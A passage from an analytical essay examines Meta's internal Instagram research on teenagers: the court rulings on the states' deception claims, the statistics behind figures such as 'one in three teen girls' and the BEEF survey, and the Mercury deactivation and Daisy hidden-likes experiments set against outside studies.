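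If the answers of 150 girls can't establish that Instagram worsens body image, answers from the same survey can't establish that it relieves loneliness either. Raychoudhury nonetheless wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens who are struggling". Facebook was more careful in its notes on the slides, where it wrote that the favourable answers did not show causation either, but "should not be ignored". Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* mistakenly applied that phrase to the disturbing findings, a small example of the misreading Facebook complained about.

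Facebook's notes did not rebut the main concern about body image. The company accepted that social comparison and body image were "important issues for users" and said this was guiding its plans. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* reported that the *Journal* responded to the release by publishing six documents, some of which Facebook had held back. The defence that the studies were small doesn't apply to everything Haugen had copied. *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary by the children's advocacy group Fairplay, includes a 2021 survey of 50,590 people in ten countries.

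### Whether the research led to protections

Finally, Facebook argued that it had acted on what it learned. In the notes, it said internal research had led to well-being guides in Instagram's Explore section and a way to report content about eating disorders. It also mentioned a control for limiting sensitive content and a way to opt out of some advertising topics. Meta made a similar argument when it settled with the Kentucky school district in May 2026, pointing to its "longstanding work to build protections like Teen Accounts", according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Teen Accounts are Instagram accounts with stricter default settings for younger users.

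Meta acted on the research by introducing these features, but it is less clear whether they helped. In the states' case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited an internal document on tools for limiting time in the apps, such as Take a Break. Its author suggested that the tools served as "proof points" but "weren't effective at reducing behaviors". The states called the tools a public relations stunt, and the judge found enough support for that theory to let a jury hear it.

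### Whether Meta's denials were false

In an order filed on 29 June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers rejected all seven of Meta's arguments for summary judgment on the deception claims. The bar for the states was low. A judge deciding such a motion must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing it, and the states, which had offered more than a hundred statements, needed only one that a jury could reasonably find deceptive.

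Meta's first argument was that it could not have misled anyone about addiction because "social media addiction" is not a recognized psychiatric condition, a position it has long held, according to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). Neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists social media addiction. Facebook made a similar point in its 2021 notes, explaining that "addiction" was the teenagers' own word and that researchers had no good consensus on a definition.

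Gonzalez Rogers replied that the DSM-5 dates from 2013 and that the psychiatric association has since defined the term. More importantly, she said the executives were speaking in general terms, not about a diagnosis, when they denied that the products were addictive. A reasonable person, she said, could take this to mean that Meta did not design its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, to their own detriment. She also declined to separate "addictive" from "problematic" or "compulsive" use, since Meta's own documents used the words interchangeably.

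This seems right about how parents would have understood Mosseri and Davis, but the states still had to prove that the apps were in fact designed that way. They had internal documents and two expert witnesses. Meta disputed whether such an addiction exists and what causes it. The judge concluded that a jury would have to decide.

Meta's second argument was that nobody could knowingly lie about a condition that science had not established, and that some employees' beliefs could not legally be attributed to the executives who spoke. The judge answered that Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis "may have had individualized knowledge". She cited emails they had sent or received, and a message in which an employee wrote that "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine in a review. The message, if accurate, shows that the employee had raised the subject with Mosseri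 directly, but not that he agreed.

Meta also argued that the states needed consumer surveys or market research to show that its statements were likely to mislead. It relied on a pet food case in which the court wanted evidence that shoppers took "biologically appropriate" to mean free of the chemical BPA. Gonzalez Rogers thought Meta's statements were much plainer, and that nobody needed a survey to interpret "I disagree with calling our products addictive". She wrote that such statements are misleading on their face if Meta did design its apps to be addictive.

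Meta's seventh argument was that 62 of the statements were puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on. Earlier in the case, the judge had accepted that some might be puffery but held that others could deceive as parts of a single alleged scheme to obscure the risks. Meta offered nothing new, and she did not decide which of the 62 were puffery.

### Whether consumer law reaches testimony to Congress

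Meta's fourth argument, based on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, has the widest consequences for overseers. The doctrine gives companies immunity from lawsuits over petitioning the government, which includes lobbying. Meta claimed this immunity for everything it had told government bodies, including Congress and a coroner's court in Barnet, London. If it had won, attorneys general could not have used consumer law to punish a company for giving a senator a misleading answer.

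A court applying the doctrine asks whether the lawsuit burdens the right to petition, whether the conduct was petitioning, and whether the statute can be read to avoid that burden. The parties mainly disputed whether Meta had been petitioning. Meta said the congressional hearings were aimed at shaping future laws. The states replied that Meta had no evidence that its witnesses were trying to influence any particular bill or government action. They also argued that the testimony was commercial speech, which the government may regulate more strictly.

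The judge settled neither point and relied instead on what Meta did with the statements afterwards. The states had produced documents about Meta's plans for winning over parents and the wide coverage it expected for its evidence to the coroner. She found this sufficient evidence that Meta had communicated the statements separately to the public as part of its messaging campaigns. She wrote that statements made in that way "cannot be immunized by simultaneously repeating them to Congress or other governmental bodies".

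So a company can't protect a misleading advertisement by also reading it out at a hearing. But the order does not establish that misleading Congress is itself punishable under consumer law. An evasive letter to a senator might still be immune if the company never publicizes it, and Facebook's reply of August 2021 comes close to that case. This is a little perverse, because a company that misleads an overseer may be safer if it doesn't repeat its claims to the public.

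The states had more to prove even for the public statements. The judge described the documents as concerning media strategy in general, and none that she quoted recorded Meta repeating to parents Mosseri's or Davis's sentence about addiction.

Apart from the immunity question, Meta's fifth argument was that 95 of the statements had no connection with business or consumer transactions, which it said 16 of the 18 states with such claims require. Its list included testimony to Congress, earnings calls, conference talks and internal talking points. Gonzalez Rogers had already held that users give Meta their personal data in exchange for Facebook and Instagram, so this exchange is Meta's main trade even though the apps are free. She added that Meta knows the press widely reports its earnings calls. Meta could still contest at trial whether it had aimed particular statements at consumers.

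Meta's sixth argument was that the First Amendment protected four statements from 2021 as opinion, including Mosseri's denial to the Senate and Zuckerberg's remark to the House about the mental health benefits of social apps. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and the judge thought it "equally plausible" that the executives had spoken to calm consumers and improve the brand. A jury could therefore have treated an answer to a congressional committee as marketing. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for attorneys general, though it only let the question go to trial.

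Criminal law covers some of what consumer law may miss, since knowingly lying to Congress about something material is a crime. But it is poorly suited to punishing evasion. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a witness does not commit perjury by giving a literally true answer that avoids the question.

### What the order left undecided

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the order a "critical win" in his office's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). It was a win in that the states could go to trial, but the judge did not find that Meta had deceived anybody. On each of the seven arguments, the judge decided only that Meta was not entitled to a ruling in its favour without a trial.

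The judge could not have gone much further, because neither side had told her which statements the claims rested on. At a hearing in April 2026, Meta's lawyers could not identify the 95 statements they called non-commercial or the 62 they called puffery. She declined to rule on any specific statement and ordered the states to identify before trial the ones they were relying on. For similar reasons, she left open Meta's objection that some claims came too late and denied the states' request for a ruling that the statements were made in commerce. She ruled for the states only on the point that Meta had not met the notice and parental consent requirements of COPPA, the children's privacy law, and she left for trial the question of whether that law applied to Meta.

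The trial would have tested these arguments, but the settlement ended it after eight days, before the advisory jury could give its view. The New Mexico jury's finding against Meta in March was based on a different state's law and different evidence.

Meta's decision to settle is weak evidence about who would have won. The Star reported that, by Meta's estimate, the four states with consumer protection claims in the trial were seeking up to $1.4 trillion in penalties. A company facing even a small chance of that has reason to pay $17 billion whether or not it thinks it lied. NPR reported that Bonta's office described the settlement's injunction as a ban on "further false, misleading, or deceptive statements". The word "further" implies earlier ones, but Meta has not admitted to making any.

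## What the surveys of teenagers measured

The dispute over what Meta's executives said depends on what its researchers had measured, and their studies varied greatly in quality. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a working paper by a Harvard team that built a searchable archive of Haugen's documents, counted 19 internal studies of teenagers' health in the material behind her complaints to the SEC. Most of the figures critics quote come from five of the leaked studies. The table lists these five and the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), Meta's large survey of harmful experiences on Instagram, which became public as a court exhibit in January 2024.

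| Study | Date | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teen Mental Health Deep Dive | October 2019 | 40 teenagers in focus groups and about 2,500 online, in the US and Britain | Bad feelings in the past month, and whether they started on Instagram |
| Hard Life Moments | November 2019 | 22,410 users aged 13 and over, in six countries | Bad experiences in the past 30 days, and whether Instagram made them better or worse |
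| Teen girls' body image | March 2020 | 15 people in a focus group and 10 keeping diaries, in the US | Comparing their looks with other people's |
| Social comparison | March and April 2020 | About 100,000 people in nine countries | Comparing themselves with others, matched with data on what they saw |
| Appearance comparison | February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | Comparing their looks, and feeling worse or better afterwards |
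| BEEF | June and July 2021 | A random sample of Instagram users | 22 kinds of bad experience, mainly in the past seven days |

### "One in three teen girls"

The best-known slide came from Hard Life Moments. According to Facebook's notes, people who reported a problem chose from five answers about Instagram's effect on it, from "a lot better" to "a lot worse". The researchers merged the two unfavourable answers, so "worse" includes girls who said Instagram had made things a little worse.

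The table below uses the girls' answers that Raychoudhury published. She didn't give the "worse" figures for body image or for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so the table shows what is left after subtracting the other two answers from 100%.

| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
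| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

Body image is the clear exception, as Facebook argued. But the survey had fewer than 150 girls, and they weren't a random sample. Even with a random sample of 150, a result of 32% would have a margin of error of seven or eight points either way.

The figure also appears twice in the *Journal* article, which makes it look like two findings. Besides the 2019 slide, Wells and colleagues quoted a March 2020 presentation, which gave 32% as the share of teenage girls who said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. That month's body-image study involved about two dozen people, far too few to produce such a percentage, so the presentation was probably repeating the November survey.

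The 32% is a conditional percentage, meaning a share of those who already report a problem, as distinct from a share of all users. To estimate the share of all teenage girls, one has to multiply it by the share who felt bad about their bodies:

share of all girls who blamed Instagram = 0.32 × share of girls who felt bad about their bodies

The result depends heavily on the share of girls who felt bad about their bodies. If that was also 32%, the share of teenage girls in the ten-country survey who felt bad about their appearance in general, the result is 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10% of all girls. If it was half, the result is 16%. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because Fairplay's summary of Hard Life Moments lists body image among the problems that over half of users had experienced.

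Neither result is one in three, but both could describe many people. About 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day in 2021, according to Wells and colleagues. If half of them were girls, 10% of the girls would be more than a million. This too is only an illustration, since the survey was not designed to represent American girls.

### Suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram

The Deep Dive's figures on suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States, are also shares of the teenagers who reported such thoughts. The researchers listed 12 feelings, from loneliness to wanting to kill oneself, and asked teenagers which they had felt in the past month. They then asked those who picked at least one whether any had started on Instagram.

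The same multiplication applies. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one in ten teenagers in each country had suicidal thoughts that month. Taken at face value, the slide's percentages give these shares of all teenagers:

- Britain: 0.13 × 0.10 = 1.3%
- United States: 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6%

These figures are still too high because, by Facebook's account, the exclusions roughly doubled the slide's percentages. Halving them gives about 0.65% for Britain and 0.3% for the United States. The actual share was 0.6%, or 16 teenagers, so the assumed base of one in ten was roughly right.

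If 16 people made up between 6% and 13% of the group on the slide, the group had only about 120 to 270 people across both countries. A few teenagers answering differently would have changed the percentages noticeably.

Fairplay dropped the condition altogether and wrote in its summary that 13% of British and 6% of American teens reported that their desire to kill themselves started on Instagram, which overstates the survey's result more than tenfold. Two other numbers in the *Journal* article probably come from the same chart. Wells and colleagues reported that more than 40% of users who felt "unattractive" said the feeling began on the app, as did about a quarter of those who felt "not good enough". If the researchers calculated these the same way, the true shares are nearer 20% and 12%.

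Facebook's corrections could mislead too. The researchers had stated that "one in five" teenagers felt worse about themselves because of Instagram, and Facebook pointed out that this was the British figure. But Raychoudhury wrote that eight in ten American teenagers said Instagram made them feel better or had no effect. That leaves about two in ten, so the two countries can't have differed by much. She also claimed that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse. The American numbers in her footnote are 346 and 137, a ratio of about 2.5.

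These percentages describe only the teenagers who answered. The researchers drew them from accounts with up-to-date email addresses, and Facebook acknowledged that such a sample did not represent Instagram's teenage users.

### The larger surveys of social comparison

After the 2019 work, Instagram's researchers closely studied girls and body image. They ran a focus group of 15 female users aged 13 to 21, chosen for their low self-esteem or poor body image. Another ten kept an online diary for five days, and the researchers interviewed seven of those for half an hour each. The phrase "perfect storm" comes from this study and described how Instagram's features combined. Participants compared themselves with the people in idealized photos, then went on to similar photos through those people's profiles and the Explore page, where an algorithm picks the posts.

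An interview study like this is a good way to find out how an app might make someone miserable, but it can't show how many people have that experience, especially when the researchers recruited people who already felt bad. Its conclusion that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat is also limited, because it is based on how the participants saw the apps. The researchers didn't measure what happened to users of each one.

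The strength of that spring's survey of about 100,000 people was that the researchers matched answers with records of what people had seen, including the number of likes on posts and how many celebrities appeared. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed reported more negative comparison and less positive comparison. In Stories, the short posts that disappear after a day, the pattern was reversed. The researchers suggested this was because Stories are less polished and do not display likes. That may be right, but people choose whom to follow, so someone who already compares herself with others may follow more celebrities.

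The ten-country survey of February 2021 matters more for judging Meta's defence, because its main results are not limited to people who already had a problem. Fairplay's summary gives these figures.

| Answer | Everyone | Teenage girls |
|---|---|---|
| Often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram | 33% | 48% |
| Often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their body or looks | 26% | 37% |
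| Felt a lot of pressure, or extreme pressure, to look perfect on Instagram | 23% | 34% |

The 2019 slide's "one in three" didn't apply to all teenage girls, but 37% of all the girls in this much larger survey said they often or always saw posts on Instagram that made them feel worse about their looks. The questions differ, and a girl could often see such posts without feeling worse overall. Still, a small sample is unlikely to explain the result. The document predates Zuckerberg's House testimony in March 2021, but that doesn't show he had read it.

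The survey also found a favourable effect that critics rarely mention. Among all respondents, 23% often or always saw content that made them feel better about their bodies, nearly as many as the 26% who saw content that made them feel worse. Apart from anything on Instagram, 32% of girls felt bad about their appearance and 44% felt bad about their weight.

### What people can know about their own harm

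Almost all of these questions require people to judge cause and effect. To say whether Instagram made her loneliness worse, a girl has to compare the past month with an imaginary one in which she had the same friends and troubles but no Instagram. She may have a good idea of the answer, especially if a particular photo ruined an evening, but she can't observe that other month, so her guess about the whole month could be wrong in either direction.

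A teenager's mood can affect how she judges Instagram's effect on her. In the Deep Dive, dissatisfied teenagers were more likely to blame Instagram, but they also took a less favourable view of other influences on them. The survey can't show whether an unhappy teenager blames the app because it hurt her or because she sees everything more negatively at the time. Facebook's notes add that teenagers rated their classmates' influence much as they rated Instagram's, and such ratings don't establish that either one causes depression.

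Self-reports can also miss harm. A boy who sleeps an hour less each night may never connect his tiredness with his phone. The Deep Dive surveyed only Instagram users, so it left out anyone who had quit because the app made them miserable.

Doctors also have difficulty judging whether social media contributed to an illness. Angela Guarda, who directs the eating disorders programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital, told Wells and colleagues that she thought Instagram and other social media played a role in the disorders of about half her patients. Her judgement deserves more weight than a teenager's survey answer because she knows the patients and the illness, but she can't observe how they would have been without the apps, and she sees only people who became ill.

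The surveys are still useful for showing who is upset and what about, and for suggesting which features to test. A company that hears the same complaint from teenagers in focus groups and then in a survey of ten countries has good reason to run an experiment. But surveys of what teenagers blame can't establish how much illness Instagram causes, and the critics who quote them as if they did are claiming more than the researchers found.

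BEEF asked mostly about events, such as receiving a sexual message from a stranger. Questions about events are much easier to answer than questions about effects, because a teenager can report such a message without imagining how her week would have gone otherwise.

### BEEF

Instagram already had a survey called TRIPS, which covered content and behaviour that broke its rules. The BEEF researchers wanted a broader survey. In a slide deck that became public as a court exhibit, Instagram (2024) explained that there were "additional causes of bad experiences" and that results from interviews, user reports and app reviews were hard to compare. The researchers chose the 22 most important issues from all these sources and asked a random sample of users about them from 27 June to 8 July 2021.

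Each person got five of the 22 questions, picked at random. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" The possible answers were yes in the last seven days, yes but longer ago, and no. If someone reported any recent experiences, the survey software picked one, and the person answered questions about where it happened, how often, who was responsible and how it felt.

The researchers planned a sample for BEEF large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between two groups of users. For a problem that a fifth of people report, the usual formula calls for about 25,000 answers to the question in each group. Each person saw only five of the 22 questions, so the survey would need more than 200,000 people in all. This figure is an estimate from the design, but it suggests that BEEF's sample was far larger than the group of 150 girls studied in 2019.

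The headline result was that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. It varied by age:

| Age | Had at least one of five issues in the past seven days |
|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 54.1% |
| 16 to 17 | 57.3% |
| 18 to 21 | 55.7% |
| 45 and over | 31.2% |

The 51.6% figure appears to be the source of the senators' claim that over half of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience each week. "Bad" is fair, but "harmful" isn't, because the 22 issues included app crashes, too many ads, too many political posts and the feeling that not enough people see one's photos, as well as bullying, self-harm and unwanted advances. Someone whose only complaint was advertising counts towards the total. But nobody answered all 22 questions, and the share with at least one bad experience would have been higher if they had. The total could therefore overstate or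 understate harm, so the individual questions are more useful.

Users aged 13 to 15 had the highest rates on eight of the 22 issues, and no other age group led on as many. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2023 that about one in eight users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. According to Instagram's deck, 68.6% of people of all ages who reported such advances said the advances came through direct messages, and 93.8% did not know the sender. 2.1% of the senders were people they knew offline.

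These answers are strong evidence that many young users were receiving sexual approaches from strangers. The figure of one in eight could be inexact, because people may misremember which week something happened or disagree about what counts as an advance, and those with a grievance may be more willing to answer a survey. Age was the last question, so the researchers knew the ages only of the 67.5% who finished. But these problems could not plausibly mean that the true figure was negligible.

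The same answers are much weaker evidence about mental illness. BEEF recorded what emotions people felt after an experience and how long they lasted, but it included no diagnosis, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time. An unwanted sexual approach to a 14-year-old is bad whether or not she becomes depressed afterwards, but in much of the public argument, people treat every finding as evidence for or against an epidemic of depression.

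One of the 22 questions did ask about causes: whether people had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that 19.2% said yes and that they had felt this way about four times in the week on average. Despite the report's title, the 19.2% refers to all respondents, not just children. The average is approximate because Instagram's researchers gave people ranges to choose from and counted "10+" as ten.

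Instagram also used BEEF to check some of its own safety work. The researchers surveyed ordinary users and a "holdout" group, from whom Instagram had withheld its well-being and related changes in the first half of 2021. Ordinary users were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The deck lists no other significant differences. Six months of work had therefore made little measurable difference to most of the problems the researchers compared. They did not compare some issues because no team was working on them.

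### Why Meta's published figures were so much lower

While BEEF stayed private, Meta published the "prevalence" of rule-breaking content in its quarterly enforcement reports, meaning the share of all views that are views of such content. For July to September 2021, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%, or five to six views in every 10,000. In BEEF, 31.1% of users aged 22 to 26 said they had seen someone being bullied in the past seven days. Even among those 45 and over, 10.6% said so.

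The two measures can both be right, because prevalence is a share of views and BEEF's rates are shares of people. Someone who looks at 100 posts a day sees 700 in a week. If 0.055% of views are of bullying and it is spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one example in that week is 1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁷⁰⁰, or about 32%. At 500 posts a day it is about 85%. These viewing habits are assumptions for illustration, and real bullying is clustered, so fewer people would see it but they would see it more often. Still, a third of users could see bullying every week even if it made up a tiny share of views.

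The gap is wider still because the two measures define harm differently. To measure prevalence, reviewers judge a sample of content against Meta's rules. BEEF respondents judged for themselves, and the survey's question about bullying covered insulting, disrespecting or excluding someone, much of which Meta's rules don't forbid. Prevalence is also poorly suited to private messages because it is based on views, so a sexual message to a 13-year-old counts as one view among billions, no matter how much it affects her.

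Béjar told the Oakland jury about this gap. Meta has answered this kind of criticism by saying that surveys of users' perceptions and prevalence figures measure different things, and that it acts on both. They do measure different things, so BEEF's higher figures don't make the prevalence figures false. But the prevalence figures Meta published give a share of views, not the share of children that parents need to judge how likely a child is to meet a bully or a predator. Meta's own researchers had designed BEEF partly because measures based on rule-breaking missed much of what upset people. Because Meta published only the lower figures, parents had a far more reassuring picture than the company did.

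Béjar has also testified that Meta restricted access to BEEF's findings even inside the company. The deck shows that its author planned to share them through a working group on bad experiences and then in small meetings with the teams responsible for each problem. Those meetings were due to begin on 4 October 2021, the day before Haugen's Senate testimony. Facebook was reportedly restricting its internal message boards around then, which makes Béjar's account plausible. But the deck is a draft from before the meetings, with the analysis still "in progress", so it doesn't show who was later allowed to see the results.

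## Whether the experiments showed that the apps cause harm

Meta's main scientific defence is that surveys can't show cause, and this is true of what its teenage users said about Instagram. In an experiment, researchers choose at random who loses an app or a feature and compare those people with the other participants, so nobody has to guess how they would have felt without the app. If the groups are large enough, they start out similar, so a later difference between them probably comes from losing the app or feature.

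Meta's two most relevant experiments were Project Mercury, in which it tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook, and Project Daisy, in which it hid the number of likes on other people's posts.

### Project Mercury

In *Hard Questions* (2017), Facebook told the public that "it's about how you use social media that matters" for well-being. Two years later, its researchers designed a deactivation study, Mercury, to test the simpler question of whether people feel better or worse without the apps. In a deactivation study, some users stop using an app for a set time and are compared with users who continue.

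The public details come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for several school districts filed in November 2025. According to the internal documents it quotes, Facebook planned to ask randomly chosen people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, Facebook would combine participants' survey answers with the apps' logs and data on their phone use. The researchers wanted to study well-being, political polarization, news consumption and social contact. They considered their design "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

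The plaintiffs describe results only from pilot tests. According to a September 2020 presentation, people who stopped using Facebook for a week had "lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison". Facebook then halted the project, attributing the participants' answers to "the existing media narrative around the company".

Published versions of the same Reuters story differ on which apps Mercury covered. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) mentions only Facebook, while KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* also mentions Instagram. Both versions have some basis, because the planned study covered both apps but the pilot result in the plaintiffs' brief concerns only Facebook. The pilot result is therefore not direct evidence about Instagram, the app at the centre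 of the dispute over teenagers.

KSL also reported that staff had assured Nick Clegg, then the head of global affairs, that the findings were valid. The brief doesn't quote any such assurance, but it does quote Clegg questioning the company's explanation, asking whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due to media conditioning/perception". An unnamed employee wrote that "the nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison". This claim is narrower than the plaintiffs', since it leaves out depression, anxiety and loneliness.

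In the best-known message, an employee compares Facebook to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet. The employee worried about how it would look "if the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The "if" suggests that the results weren't in yet, although the brief gives no date. The message is good evidence that staff foresaw the accusation of concealment, but weak evidence about Facebook's effects on people.

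The plaintiffs cite ten exhibits on Mercury, including the study design, the Nielsen contract and the results slides. None is known to have been unsealed. IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (July 2026) reported that most of the documents behind the brief were still not public. Outsiders therefore can't check how many people took part in the pilot, how old they were or how much better they felt. They also can't be sure there was a random comparison group, though the employee's word "causal" suggests there was.

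No jury examined this evidence in the first school district's case either. In *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to end Breathitt County's case without a trial, but the case settled in May 2026.

### Whether expectations explain the result

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped Mercury because its method was flawed. IBTimes UK reported that he described the work the plaintiffs had highlighted as a "pilot" within a larger project. He said it showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them "felt better when they stopped using it".

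This kind of bias is a real problem. In a drug trial, researchers can give half the patients a dummy pill without telling them which they got, but nobody can give up Facebook without noticing. A participant who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may expect a pleasant week and rate it accordingly. She may also guess what the researchers hope to hear, or want to believe that a week's effort was worthwhile. In simple terms:

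measured improvement = effect of leaving Facebook + effect of expecting to feel better

A survey of mood gives only the total.

But Facebook's researchers could have foreseen this when they designed the study in 2019. Companies run pilots to find such problems before paying for the full study, and they usually fix them by improving the design. If people had expected to feel better without Facebook and then hadn't, their expectations would also have made the result stronger evidence in the company's favour.

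Stone's account may mean that the improvement appeared mainly among people who already distrusted Facebook. Even so, they might have felt better because they expected to, or because they were right that Facebook was bad for them. People who have noticed that Facebook upsets them probably have more to gain from leaving than people who enjoy it.

Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways, though none is perfect:

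- They can measure something that people can't easily talk themselves into, such as how long they sleep.
- They can ask the comparison group to give up something else with a bad reputation, so that both groups expect to benefit.
- They can recruit people for a study of news and politics, without drawing attention to mood. This would have been partly true of Mercury.
- They can have everyone quit for a short time and then let one group return.

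Unlike outsiders, Facebook could also change the app for a random set of users without telling them what it was testing, as it had in the emotion experiment it published in 2014. That experiment caused a public outcry because the users hadn't knowingly agreed to take part, so the company had reason to be wary of repeating it. Hiding likes was a milder change of the same kind.

### Project Daisy

Meta developed Daisy in response to earlier research in which teenagers said they worried about getting too few likes. Among those who had started a post and abandoned it, 70% said they had felt "anxious or stressed" about whether to post, according to the documents in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*. The prototype hid the like counts on other people's posts but still showed people the counts on their own.

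Instagram gave the prototype to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks in November and December 2019. A large test made sense because hiding the counts from a girl does little to comfort her if her friends can still see them. The table gives the average answers of about 2,700 younger users in each group in the final survey in January 2020, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question | Likes visible | Likes hidden |
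|---|---|---|
| How good they felt when looking at their feed | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How much they cared about the likes on their posts | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often they compared their likes with other people's | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easily they could see which posts were popular | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Whether hiding likes would make Instagram better for them | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Hiding likes made young people compare them less often, by about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores are spread). But they felt no better when they looked at their feeds. The Harvard team nonetheless wrote that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. That claim seems to rest on the last question, which asked for an opinion about the feature and didn't measure mood.

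Instagram's researchers estimated in a separate analysis that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2% overall. Daisy may also have improved mood slightly, because a survey with about 2,700 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one. Meta has long called Daisy's results inconclusive, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. That is fair for the results on mood, but not for those on comparing likes.

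The company estimated that Daisy also reduced Instagram's revenue by 1%, give or take 0.9 points. Users of all ages gave about 1.2% fewer likes, wrote 2.1% fewer comments and spent 0.3% less time in the app. Among teenagers, the drop in time spent was too small to distinguish from chance.

Facebook tested its own version of Daisy in Australia. Teenagers there worried less about being judged for what they posted, while older users had never worried much about likes. Facebook's team recommended dropping Daisy on Facebook because likes were "not a top concern for people". Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, and the Harvard team reasonably objected that teenagers' concerns had counted for less than the majority's.

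Staff tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020, but admitted that the research didn't strongly support it and called the decision "a judgment call". They recommended it partly because policy makers, journalists and academics were enthusiastic. That launch didn't happen, and a later document set out two options: launching Daisy with changes and more research, or blocking it because it missed commercial targets, including revenue.

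Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on. It explained that some people found hidden counts helpful while others found them annoying, which fits the survey. But few people change such settings. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram, testified in Oakland that only 0.165% of teenagers had turned on a later feature that reminded them to take breaks, Platformer reported.

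The states presented the 1% loss of revenue as evidence that Meta had put money first. The documents partly support this, because staff considered blocking the launch on commercial grounds. But the documents also record a drawback for users, who relied on like counts to find good posts. Under the August settlement, Meta must hide like counts for teenagers by default.

### What outside experiments found

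Economists had already published a longer experiment of the same kind as Mercury's pilot. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (March 2020), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues studied American adults who used Facebook for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid a randomly chosen group of them to stay off it for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Nearly 3,000 people took part, according to Tech.co's *Just How Bad Is Facebook For Us?* Stanford Magazine reported that those who left Facebook spent more time offline and became less politically polarized, but knew less about the news.

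The overall well-being of participants who took a break from Facebook improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Newport's *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook* quotes the researchers as saying that about 80% of these participants agreed the break had been good for them. This gives Meta's objection some support, because people rated the break much more favourably than the change in their well-being would suggest. The researchers also texted participants to ask how they felt at that moment, and those answers improved too little to rule out chance.

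A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and six weeks off Instagram improved it by 0.041. Wakerell-Cruz, in *6-week Facebook, Instagram break linked to improved mental health*, reports that about 36,000 people took part and that the researchers paid about 27% of them to stay off for the full six weeks. The comparison group also quit, but only for the first week.

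An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. Such a small average could still hide serious harm to a minority. If 5% of users improved by 1.2 standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would also be 0.06. The study's exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mostly from women under 25, which is consistent with the complaints of the teenage girls in Meta's surveys. In Stanford's *Tuning out*, a researcher on the earlier experiment had also warned that it measured only average effects.

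These results help in judging Mercury. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, researchers need about 4,400 people in each group. With 100 in each, they could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.4 or more. If Facebook's pilot was small and still found clear improvements on all four measures, luck or participants' expectations probably exaggerated them. If it was large, the result deserves more weight. Meta could help settle this by releasing the slides.

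The 2020 experiment also weakens the claim that Meta stopped looking for causal evidence when it halted Mercury. The experiment was part of a project that Meta ran with academics to study the election, and Meta employees were among the authors. Meta was therefore supporting a much better deactivation study within weeks of the Mercury presentation, although it still didn't publish Mercury's result. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin–Madison professor who observed the project, called its studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

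### Why scientists still disagree

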